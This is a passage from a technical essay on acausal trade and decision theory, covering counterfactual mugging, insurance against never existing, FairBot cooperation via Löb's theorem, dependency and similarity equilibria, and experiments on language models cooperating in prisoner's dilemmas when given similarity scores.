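Correlation doesn't change this, however strong it is. Suppose that if there had been a universe of octopuses instead, its ruler would have made the same choices as this person 99% of the time. The person's choice is then good evidence about what the ruler would have done. But the person knows that the octopus universe isn't actual, so what would have happened there doesn't affect the expected value of v. On the most natural reading of the example, neither evidential nor causal decision theorists need Armstrong's caveat.

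They do need it if a "universe" is only one region of a larger reality and v is added up over all the regions. Suppose there are two regions, one with humans and one with octopuses. The octopus region adds a million to v if the octopuses are happy and subtracts a million if they are miserable. Their ruler would like a statue of herself in the human region, which would cost the person 1 unit of u. The person thinks there is a 60% chance that she makes the octopuses happy if the person builds the statue, and a 50% chance if not. She makes them miserable otherwise. Then

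E(v | build) = C + 0.6 × 1,000,000 − 0.4 × 1,000,000 = C + 200,000

E(v | don't build) = C + 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = C.

The octopuses are now in a distant region of the same reality, and the person is in the same position as Clippy. This depends on v being added up region by region. If v assigned a single number to the whole of reality, v would be C again, because the whole would contain humans.

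The caveat also matters if the person evaluates policies without updating. Suppose that only one of the two universes exists, and that the octopus universe had a prior probability of q. If the octopus universe exists, its ruler responds as before to what the person would have done. A policy of building the statue gains 200,000 units if there are octopuses and loses 1 unit if there are humans. It is worthwhile if 200,000 × q > 1 − q, so q only has to exceed about 1 in 200,000. But by the time the person can build anything, they know that the octopuses don't exist.

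All this assumes that the person is certain that humans exist. If octopuses might be simulating the person, and v doesn't count a simulated person as human, the person can't be sure that v is C. The person might even be able to affect v causally, through whoever is watching the simulation.

### Paying for a coin that has already landed

Counterfactual mugging, from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), is the standard example of giving up something real for the sake of a ruled-out world. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Updateless agents pay after tails because, before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 more than a policy of refusing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have committed yourself to paying by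 signing a contract to lose $1,000 if you ever refused, but you first hear of the game after the coin has landed.

In a postscript, Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of the multiverse and that you don't care about the rest. The $10,000 therefore exists only in a ruled-out world. Without these assumptions, another version of you might receive the money in another branch, which would make this a case about a distant region.

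Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* shows how an agent can come to pay Omega without deciding to ignore what it has seen. The agent has a list of programs that might describe the world, and preferences about how each of them runs. When it receives an observation, it keeps even the programs that the observation contradicts, and considers how each program would run if the agent's decision procedure gave one output or another. A program that runs the same way whatever the output doesn't affect the comparison, so the agent can drop that term, but it never drops a term just because the term concerns a world that turned out not to be actual.

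A commenter on Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Suppose Omega told you that you would have received $10,000, but that a simulation showed you refusing to pay on tails. The commenter argued that you would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and that if you want to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y, then "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X". Another commenter was not persuaded, arguing that the coin had already landed on the losing side and paying now couldn't improve the chance of getting $10,000.

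Some people who favour paying have used a symmetric version of the game. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 every time, and people who always refuse get nothing. This is a good argument against causal decision theory, but a weaker argument for ignoring what you have learned. An evidential decision theorist would pay too, because paying after heads is evidence that they would have paid after tails.

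Updateless agents also have to consider every other being they might have met. One commenter imagined No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p, and otherwise Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Others replied that No-mega is no longer a serious possibility once you have met Omega, but this relies on updating, which an updateless agent is not supposed to do. A better reply was that meeting Omega has a higher prior probability than meeting Omega while No-mega is also watching. The agent still has to judge how likely No-mega is to reward people who never meet Omega.

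### Insurance sold too late

Armstrong thought that an agent usually has a practical reason to become the kind that pays Omega. An agent that foresees games like Omega's can expect to make money by changing how it decides, so it will change before any coin is tossed. In the 2017 part of *Acausal trade* on non-existence insurance, he argued that an agent lacks this reason when the deal is with agents who might have existed in its place.

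Suppose Omega tells you there was a 50% chance you would have been born with completely different values, ones you think are stupid. Should you now do something to promote them, because the person with those values would have done something for yours? The arrangement would work like insurance, in that you give something up if you exist, and your values get help if you don't.

We can adapt the story of Clippy and Stapley to show why such insurance might be attractive. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two exists, and the other never does. As before, whichever one exists can make 1 of the item it values or 10 of the item the other values. Under the deal, it makes 10 of the other's item:

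| | Paperclips if Clippy exists | Paperclips if Stapley exists | Expected paperclips before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Deal | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The deal is ten times as good for paperclips, and by symmetry for staples too. But Armstrong argues that such insurance against never existing always comes too late. Clippy can't agree to anything before the toss, because it doesn't exist yet. Once it exists, it knows that there is no Stapley and never will be, so it would give up a paperclip and gain nothing by keeping the deal.

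He compared this with an agent that meets Omega without ever having thought about such games. It already knows that the coin landed tails, and it gains nothing by undoing its good luck in knowing this. It also can't save the deal by committing itself while it is briefly uncertain. Suppose Omega replaces the coin toss with the question of whether 17 × 19 = 323. The agent may not know the answer for a second or two. Armstrong thought it sensible to work out the answer rather than hurry to make a promise first.

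Armstrong allowed some exceptions. If somebody had simulated both agents before creating one of them, the simulated agents could have profited from a deal. An agent that isn't sure whether it is such a simulation might therefore agree to a deal. A large network of agents that enforced these deals would also make complying profitable.

One exception is modal realism, the view that every possible world is as real as our own. If it is true, Stapley exists in another world, and Clippy may care about the paperclips there. Armstrong thought trade between them would be ordinary acausal trade, because he saw no philosophical difference between separate worlds and disconnected parts of one world. Suppose Clippy uses conditional expectations, cares equally about paperclips in both worlds, and gives modal realism a probability of m. By making staples, it loses 1 paperclip and gains an expected 10m,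 so it should keep the deal if m is above 0.1. Dai went further and suggested that agents should by default plan for a multiverse in which every mathematical structure exists, since nobody can rule it out.

### Replies to the insurance argument

One response to Armstrong is that the agent was never giving up a sure profit. Soares defends a version of this for functional decision theory and its relatives, using a case called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and takes them to the city only if he predicts they will pay him $10,000 when they get there. At the cash machine, a causal decision theorist thinks walking away would save $10,000. Soares imagines the reply, "your counterfactuals are broken, if I don't pay then I die". If the driver predicts accurately, people who would walk away never reach the city.

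Carlsmith suggested that being plainly wrong about what would happen might be worse than turning down a sure gain. Soares agreed that this would be a fair objection to his view, unlike the charge that he gives up guaranteed money. He also argued that pointing out that real predictors make mistakes doesn't help, because we can split the problem into a case where the driver reasoned correctly and one where he didn't. Everybody agrees that the hitchhiker should keep the money in the second case, so the dispute is about the first.

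However, this argument doesn't apply to Armstrong's case. If the prediction was accurate, the hitchhiker can't be in the city and then walk away at the cash machine. But an agent can refuse Omega after tails without contradiction, because Omega would have asked for the $100 anyway. Clippy can also make a paperclip without contradicting its own existence if a coin toss created it. Soares's reasoning would apply if somebody had built Clippy only because they predicted that it would make staples.

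*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents updateless choices as "cooperating with your past self". That makes paying Omega easier to understand, since your earlier self would have wanted you to pay. But it seems to support Armstrong's position, because Clippy had no past self before the coin toss.

An artificial agent did have a creator, though. In a comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one participant proposed that an agent "do what my creator would want me to do", as if the creator had filled in the best response to every possible input in advance. Another called this "pass the buck" decision theory. Suppose Clippy's creator values paperclips and staples equally. The creator can expect 10 items if whichever agent exists keeps the deal, and 1 if not. This creator existed before the coin toss and could commit to the deal in time. A creator who wanted only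 paperclips would have no reason to toss the coin.

Hearing about the deal late may not matter. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents that have given some possibilities no prior probability because they hadn't thought of them. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it adds it to its prior and reconsiders its plan. A Clippy that first hears of Stapley after the toss could do the same, and ask what it would have agreed to if it had thought of Stapley earlier. On this approach, it would make the staples.

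Armstrong anticipated such replies. He argued that even if an ideal agent had some abstract reason to accept the deal, an agent that didn't accept it would never profit from changing its mind. Humans aren't ideal functional decision theorists, so neither they nor the agents they build need to accept it. This argument gives agents that use their current beliefs a convincing reason not to start buying such insurance, but it gives an agent that is already updateless no reason to stop. An updateless agent doesn't judge a policy by whether it is profitable given what the agent now knows.

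### Trading with someone who doesn't exist

*Counterfactual trade* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that people already do something similar to trading with a ruled-out world. You help a friend in trouble, knowing that they will never repay you, because they would have helped you if your positions were reversed. In that reversed situation, your friend helps you for the same reason. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that the rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you could have come from exchanges like this. It might also explain why people feel less obliged to strangers, since it is harder to imagine changing places with them.

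One reader asked how anybody could trade with a figment of their own imagination, when the friend you help is real but the one who helps you is imaginary. Cotton-Barratt answered that a large multiverse may contain people very like you and your friend with their positions reversed. Alternatively, it may be useful to act as if you were trading with imaginary people, because real people who also follow this rule will then help you. Another reader pointed out that the multiverse answer makes this ordinary acausal trade with someone who exists. The other answer makes it a rule of thumb for dealing with real people. Neither answer explains why an agent should help someone who exists nowhere.

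It also isn't always clear who the counterfactual partner is. One reader gave the example of a white slaveowner in nineteenth-century America who tries to imagine a world in which he and a man he has enslaved had changed places. Society would have to be so different that neither would be recognisably the same person. Cotton-Barratt agreed that such counterfactuals are underspecified, and thought people would be less willing to trade when the counterfactual is hard to imagine.

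The timing of insurance came up again in a later online debate about whether civilisations could insure each other against being destroyed by their own AI. One side doubted that civilisations good at avoiding this would insure those that were bad at it. The other side answered that a civilisation may not yet know which kind it is. Suppose several civilisations each estimate their risk at 50%, and each could learn by thinking further that its risk is close to either 0% or 100%. They would all prefer to make the deal before doing that thinking. They already exist when they agree, so Armstrong's objection doesn't apply to them, though it would apply to a civilisation that had already learned it was safe.

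Another participant in that debate defended trading with agents who turn out not to exist. An agent willing to do so has more potential partners, and some of them may offer very good terms because they badly want protection against never existing. But the agent will often give something up for a partner who doesn't exist, so the terms have to make up for this, as Omega's offer of 100 to 1 does.

Being willing to honour such a deal doesn't by itself create one. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that updateless choice is the best way to exploit coordination that already exists, but that it doesn't help to establish coordination between agents who have never thought about each other. Clippy can keep its side of a bargain with Stapley only if something ensures that Stapley would have kept the same bargain.

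## What links the choices of agents who cannot interact

Armstrong got Clippy and Stapley to cooperate by stipulating that they reason identically and know it. Without that stipulation, agents need another reason to expect their choices to be linked. They might be copies, think alike, predict each other, or read each other's programs.

### Copies and agents who think alike

Two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same input must give the same output, just as two calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a defence of functional decision theory, calls this "subjunctive dependence". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) objects that causal decision theorists ignore this dependence when they hold a copy's choice fixed, since one copy can't cooperate while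 the other defects.

Whether two agents choose alike depends on their inputs as well as their program. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples, so they can't be the same in every detail. They choose alike only if each treats its situation as the same choice between making 1 of the item it wants and 10 of the item the other wants. Exact copies are also rare. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that two agents built on language models would need the same underlying model, stored at the same numerical precision, with the same surrounding software and instructions.

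Agents who merely think alike are much more common. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* is the idea that humans may already have partners of this kind. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), the universe is probably big enough to contain vast numbers of civilisations, and some of their members probably reason very much as we do. If we decide to give some weight to their goals, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours, even if nobody has identified a particular partner.

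An agent might also work out for itself how similar others are. Most models of learning agents keep the agent's policy separate from its beliefs about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents whose hypotheses are about whole universes, including the agent itself. In some of these universes, another agent works in the same way. An agent that takes such hypotheses seriously will expect more cooperation from the other agent when it considers cooperating. The link strength k then follows from the agent's beliefs, although it depends on how much weight the agent initially gave those hypotheses.

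### Prediction and simulation

A predictor's choice is linked to the agent's only if the predictor acts on the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, they cooperate with probability 0.9 if the agent cooperates and 0.1 if it defects, so k is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If they always defect, k is zero, no matter how accurate their predictions are.

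For two agents to trade, each has to respond to the other. Suppose Clippy simulates Stapley and copies whatever the simulated Stapley does. If Stapley works the same way, the simulated Stapley has to simulate Clippy, which has to simulate Stapley, and the process never ends.

A little randomness fixes this. Suppose each program has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately every time it runs, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice. After about 100 levels on average, one of the simulated programs cooperates immediately. Every program above it then does the same, so Clippy and Stapley both cooperate. Against a program that always defects, such a program cooperates only 1% of the time.

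### Cooperation by proof

Programs that can read each other's code can base their choices on it without running each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes CliqueBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit CliqueBot, but it defects even against a program that differs from it only in formatting.

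FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also be used to prove things about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious, since each one's choice seems to require the other's choice first. The result follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", then it can prove S. Here S is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

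1. If there is a proof of S, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and S will be true.
2. Peano arithmetic can prove step 1, because it only concerns how two programs run.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove S.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

No real program can search through proofs forever, but two FairBots that only consider proofs up to a certain length also cooperate once that limit is high enough. The survey cites recent work that formalises the theory in the proof checker Lean and automates the proofs of cooperation.

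Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither designer could do better by submitting a different program. Two CliqueBots are an example. With Clippy's payoffs, each designer gets 10, while a designer who submitted anything else would meet defection and get at most 1. A causal decision theorist would be willing to submit CliqueBot, because the opponent reads the code and so the choice of code affects what the opponent does. In that case, v is an ordinary part of utility that the designer can change. The cooperation is acausal only if the programs know each other's code without either having received it.

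### What is available to strangers

Agents in separate universes can't send each other their code. Clippy could try to guess which programs are likely to exist elsewhere, and simulate them or prove things about them. But a proof about the wrong program is useless, and the partner would have to make an equally good guess about Clippy.

Similarity requires less information. Clippy has itself as one example of how a mind of its kind reasons, and it can consider how common such minds are likely to be. Treutlein therefore distinguishes evidential cooperation from acausal trade in which agents reach an agreement by simulating each other, although the two have a lot in common. In evidential cooperation, the agents do not bargain, and each agent's choice depends on what it believes about the others, including whether they exist.

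### Dependency equilibria

A Nash equilibrium holds the other players' choices fixed, so it isn't much use for agents who think their choices are linked. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed an alternative called a *dependency equilibrium*. It assigns a probability to every combination of the players' choices, such that any choice a player makes with nonzero probability has the highest conditional expected utility for that player. Treutlein extended the concept to players who are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances.

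If a player is certain to cooperate, its expected utility given that it defects is undefined. Spohn's definition avoids this problem by taking a limit. We start with probabilities that leave every combination of choices possible, then let the probabilities of the unlikely combinations shrink towards zero.

Suppose Clippy and Stapley almost certainly both cooperate, and nearly all the remaining probability is on both defecting. Clippy then expects about 10 paperclips if it cooperates and about 1 if it defects. Stapley's position is symmetric, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Now suppose they almost certainly both defect, and if either cooperates, the other still almost certainly defects. Clippy then expects about 1 paperclip if it defects and almost none if it cooperates, so mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium.

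Many other outcomes also qualify. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for players who have only probabilistic beliefs about who the others are. Treutlein proved that any Pareto improvement on such an equilibrium, meaning an outcome that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, is a dependency equilibrium. We can see why if each agent can divide its time between the two items. If Clippy spends a fraction x of its time on staples and Stapley spends a fraction y on paperclips, there will be

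(1 − x) + 10y paperclips and (1 − y) + 10x staples.

Without cooperation, x and y are both zero and each agent gets 1. If Clippy spends all its time on staples and Stapley spends only a fifth of its time on paperclips, Clippy gets 2 and Stapley gets 10.8. Both are better off, though Stapley gains much more. This is an equilibrium as long as each agent would stop helping if the other did anything else. An agent that changed its plan could then get at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

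The result depends entirely on what we suppose would happen if a player changed its plan, and the definition lets us choose that supposition. The theorem therefore shows that beliefs that support trade can be consistent. It doesn't show that two agents will have those beliefs, or which of the many possible trades they will make. If the players' choices are independent, a dependency equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and in Treutlein's main model each player then pursues only its own values.

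### Similarity equilibria

Kundu and colleagues specify the link between players' choices more fully, by fixing one number in advance. In a symmetric game, this number, b, is the probability that another player will change its strategy in the same way if you change yours. A strategy is a *similarity equilibrium* if, when everyone follows it, no player can gain by switching to another strategy that each other player also adopts with probability b. When b is 0, this is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players must choose whichever strategy is best if everyone follows it.

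Suppose both players cooperate in the common version of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one considers always defecting. If it did, the other would also defect with probability b, so the first would expect 5(1 − b) + b = 5 − 4b. This is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation if b is at least 1/2.

But a player could also defect just occasionally. Suppose it defects with probability e. The other then defects with probability be, and the first player's expected payoff is

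3 + e(2 − 3b − be).

For a very small e, this is above 3 if b is below 2/3, so full cooperation is an equilibrium only if b ≥ 2/3. With b = 0.6, for example, always defecting would bring an average of 2.6, but defecting 10% of the time would bring 3.014. Agents who defect only occasionally rarely do so at the same time, so they usually get the 5 when they defect.

Now suppose both players defect, and one considers cooperating with probability e. Its expected payoff is

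1 + e(4b − 1 − be),

which is above 1 for a small enough e whenever b is greater than 1/4. Full defection is therefore an equilibrium only if b ≤ 1/4. When b is between 1/4 and 2/3, both players cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b). At b = 1/2, for instance, they each cooperate two thirds of the time and get about 2.56 on average.

If players could only switch completely between cooperating and defecting, the thresholds for k would be 1/2 and 1/3. These are the values that matter in this game when the other player always cooperates with a cooperator or never cooperates with a defector. Allowing players to randomise makes both full cooperation and full defection harder to sustain.

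Some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of b. The theory also takes b as given, so an agent can use it to decide how to act on a link but not to work out how strong the link is.

### What language models do

Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models, chosen partly to keep costs down. Each model played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where cooperating always loses a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. The researchers instructed the model to maximise its own points, and told it that the other agent had the same information and made decisions in a way that was a certain percentage similar to its own. They varied this percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, with 10 samples for each decision. In this game, the only similarity equilibrium is full cooperation when similarity is above 50% and full defection when it is below 50%.

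When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given similarity scores, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more often as the score rose to 80%, where it cooperated 70% of the time, but less often above that, and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, cooperating only slightly more often at high scores.

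Changing the payoffs had roughly the effect the theory predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10, which lowers the threshold to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly all the time once scores reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made little difference. When Gemini reasoned for longer, it switched sharply from defection to cooperation at around 50%.

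Another model then checked the players' written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Getting the most points for oneself was important for every model at every score. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases, while concern for the two players' combined points was mostly absent. Written reasoning may not reveal everything that leads to a choice, but it suggests that the models mostly cooperated because they expected to get more points for themselves.

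GPT-5.4 mini argued at 100% similarity that defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two players who reason alike will both defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes argued this way too, but at 80% similarity it also argued the opposite, that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting only 1.4. Both arguments assume that the players will reach the same conclusion, but this assumption helps determine which choice is better only in the second argument. In the first, defecting has already been judged better, and the assumption only predicts that the other player will defect too.

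The models also differed in how they interpreted similarity scores. Most assumed that a player who is 60% similar copies your choice with probability 60% and otherwise defects, which makes k equal to 0.6 and cooperating worthwhile. A few assumed that the player makes the opposite choice the other 40% of the time, so k is only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Under that assumption, a 60% score favors defecting, and cooperating isn't worthwhile until the score reaches 75%.

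Similarity had less effect when there were more players. In a three-player game, each player could keep one point or contribute it to a pool, which grew by half and was shared equally. Gemini cooperated at high rates once the similarity score reached 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude never cooperated. Kundu and colleagues suggest that if each of the other two players is 50% similar, there is only a 25% chance that both will cooperate. But each contribution is worth the same whether or not the third player contributes, and their own theory puts the threshold at 1/2 in both games. The models therefore cooperated less than they should have under the theory.

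These results show how models respond to being told that they are similar, not whether their choices are linked. Gemini and Claude also cooperated when the score compared random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either player. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Wording also mattered, as Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference when the instructions described how different the players were instead of how similar.

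Similarity scores based on the models' actual behavior can still lead them to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues gave five models the same personality questions or moral dilemmas, calculated how often their answers agreed, and told them this score before they played. The average payoff was about 1.72, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When the score came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models often gave different answers, the average payoff was only 1.02. It rose to 1.62 when the models saw each other's answers and explanations and judged their own similarity. They apparently took a similar style of reasoning as evidence of similarity even where their answers differed.

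Kundu and colleagues cite other recent studies with similar findings. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) found that models cooperate because they expect another player to reach the same conclusion, not because it is the same model. Long and Teplica (2025) found that models in a repeated game changed how much they contributed when told they were playing against their own model. Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models leaned more toward evidential decision theory, and Anthropic reported the same pattern in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

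The theory of embedded agents has also led to an experiment. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that model agents that plan ahead settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The agents were not given a similarity score but inferred how alike they were from records of how they had played with each other, or of how each had played against the same characters. The researchers propose an "embedded equilibrium" to replace the Nash equilibrium for such agents. Agents that share no history would start without such records.

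### What people do

People also seem to cooperate more with those they consider similar. In *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, Fischer and Savranevski (2023) had 504 students play a single game for money. Pairs of students first sat side by side, guessing whether sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or a tossed coin, and could see some of each other's answers. They then played in separate cubicles. In the prisoner's dilemma, 64.5% of those who rated their partner's thinking as fairly similar to their own cooperated, compared with 46.8% of those who rated it as less similar.

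Fischer and Savranevski also varied the payoffs. They calculated how likely two players must be to choose alike for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. This threshold is 5/7 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation fell from 73.6% of players at a threshold of 61% to 43.5% at a threshold of 83%. This fits the idea that people take the link between their choices into account. But a higher threshold also means less to gain from cooperation, so people might cooperate less without thinking about similarity.

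The students also rated their partners after choosing, so people who had just cooperated may have wanted to think their partner was like them. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* cites experiments in which players guess that others will do what they themselves intend to do. Some researchers attribute this to evidential reasoning and to how much people care about others. It could also mean people decide first and form their expectations afterwards.

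### The probability of an act one won't choose

If Clippy is certain to cooperate, it can't calculate k, because probabilities conditional on its defecting are undefined. Soares and Fallenstein note that this problem affects any deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of itself.

Making Clippy slightly uncertain doesn't solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will take the best available act only if cosmic rays disrupt its hardware. Taking that act would be evidence of damage, so the agent would expect to pay for repairs if it took the act, and might wrongly reject it.

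The same thing can happen to Clippy. Suppose it is almost certain to cooperate, and would defect only because of a fault in its own circuits. Stapley would almost certainly still cooperate, because the fault would affect only Clippy. Then k is close to zero, and defecting would bring 11 paperclips instead of 10. But if Clippy would defect only because its reasoning had led it to, Stapley would have followed the same reasoning, so k is close to 1. Whether Clippy should cooperate therefore depends on what it thinks would make it defect, even though it almost certainly won't.

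### The tickle defence

The *tickle defence* of evidential decision theory is the argument that an agent's inclination may already reveal everything its choice would reveal. In the smoking lesion problem, the "tickle" is the desire to smoke that someone might notice before deciding. Noticing it would leave them no reason to abstain. Ellery Eells developed an influential version of the argument in the 1980s.

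The defence could also rule out acausal trade. Suppose Clippy and Stapley always lean the same way, and are equally likely to lean towards cooperating or defecting. Each then independently acts against its leaning 10% of the time. Before Clippy notices its leaning, the probability that Stapley cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% given that Clippy cooperates and 18% given that it defects, so k is 0.64. Once Clippy notices that it leans towards cooperating, the probability that Stapley cooperates is 90% whatever Clippy does, so k is zero and Clippy should defect.

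This defence doesn't work for exact copies, because they share every step of their reasoning, including the last. If Clippy notices that it leans towards cooperating and then changes its mind, Stapley does the same. The defence is a bigger problem for agents who are only broadly alike, since they may share an inclination but act on it differently. Unfortunately for acausal trade, most potential partners are probably like that.

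Self-knowledge doesn't always remove an unwanted link. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent that invests in a company with a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse, the researcher sends a message that explains this setup and asks for $100 million.

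The message tells an evidential decision theorist that either it pays or there is a scandal, but not both, and this is news to the agent however well it knows its own inclinations. It infers that there is no scandal if it pays and there is one if it refuses, so it pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An agent that would pay loses about $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses about $0.6 million. Conditional expectations give full weight to the scandal, which is part of v, even though neither a copy's choice nor a prediction determines whether it happens.

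### Logical counterfactuals

Functional decision theorists want k to include the link with a copy but not the link with the scandal. To do this, they have to say what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave an output that it can't give. Philosophers call such a claim a *counterpossible*, and many writers on functional decision theory call it a *logical counterfactual*.

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no satisfactory theory of counterpossible reasoning existed. A decade later, Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* found many theories of counterpossibles but no agreement about which to use. He thinks the problem is solvable and rarely arises for people, because most people don't know exactly what procedure they follow. They can imagine that their procedure, whatever it is, recommends something else, which is possible because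 they might have had a different procedure. Schwarz had similarly asked why functional decision theorists don't simply have the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given act.

An artificial agent that can read its own source code may be in a harder position, because it knows which function it computes and has to imagine that function giving an output it doesn't give. Kocurek suggests treating this as imagining that some terms mean something different, which avoids impossible worlds and keeps the probabilities consistent. He acknowledges that this isn't a complete theory, since an agent also needs to know which reinterpretations are reasonable.

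A more recent post, *operationalizing fdt*, tries to define cause and effect among logical facts. Statisticians can often infer what causes what by checking which variables are independent of each other given the values of others. The post proposes to do the same for mathematical facts, using the probabilities an agent assigns to them before it has worked them out. This requires some way for the agent to forget what it already knows, and the post offers several ideas without settling on one. One step of its final procedure still relies on intuition, which the post says a proper formalisation would eliminate.

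Without such a theory, the value of k is clear only in extreme cases. It is 1 if Clippy and Stapley compute the same function, and 0 if their programs have nothing in common. If the programs differ in a few lines, somebody has to judge whether those lines matter. MacDermott and colleagues represent the logical link as an arrow in a causal graph, from the agent's policy to its twin's. The graph shows what follows from the arrow, but the person drawing the graph has to decide whether to include the arrow.

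### Whose choices can an agent use?

Even a strong correlation may be useless to an agent that tries to exploit it. Suppose Clippy and Stapley both have a habit of helping others, and neither has heard of acausal trade. Their choices may be closely linked. Clippy then learns about acausal influence and decides to cooperate only if it expects to gain. Clippy's choice now comes from a calculation that Stapley never makes, so the choice may no longer be evidence about Stapley's habit.

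On this argument, an agent can deliberately use only its links with others who also take acausal influence into account. Stapley's habit may still bring Clippy paperclips, but Clippy would get them anyway. The restriction greatly reduces the number of possible partners but doesn't rule them out. An agent that reasons about acausal trade can still be evidence about others that do the same, including those that decide against trading.

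People disagree about how far the link extends. Some think that even a difference in mood or circumstances could break it, so that an agent's choice is evidence only about what its near-copies will choose. Others think two agents' choices are linked if both agents follow the same decision theory and face the same abstract choice.

The first view is especially bad for trade, because agents that think alike may also tend to want the same things. Suppose there are as many agents like Clippy as like Stapley, and Clippy cares about paperclips everywhere. If Clippy cooperates, this is evidence that other paperclip makers cooperate too, each giving up 1 paperclip, and that staple makers cooperate, each adding 10. With large numbers of both, cooperating is worthwhile for Clippy only if its link with the staple makers is more than a tenth as strong as its link with the other paperclip makers.

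## How much help an unseen partner can be expected to give

So far, Clippy has known that Stapley exists, what it wants and what it can make. An agent that hopes to trade with a partner no signal can reach has to guess all of this.

### Agents in separate rooms

Armstrong's 2017 series on acausal trade begins with a simple model of N rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability pᵢ and wants to maximise its own utility, uᵢ. It can act only in its own room, where it can give up some of uᵢ to raise the utility of agents in other rooms. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. Armstrong left out infinite worlds and any trade with agents who might have existed but don't. He called a deal fair if both sides gain the same amount.

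Suppose there are two rooms, and that helping is easy at first but gets harder. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, each further unit costs it x. Giving an amount g of help therefore costs

∫₀ᵍ x dx = g²/2.

If both agents certainly exist and each matches the other's help, g, each has a net gain of g − g²/2. This is highest when g is 1, where each gives up 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

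Now suppose each agent thinks the other exists with probability q. An agent that gives g loses g²/2 for certain but receives g in return only with probability q, so it expects to gain qg − g²/2. It should increase g until its marginal loss, which is g, equals q. Its expected gain is then q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

| Probability that the other exists | Help given | Cost | Expected help received | Expected gain |
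|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

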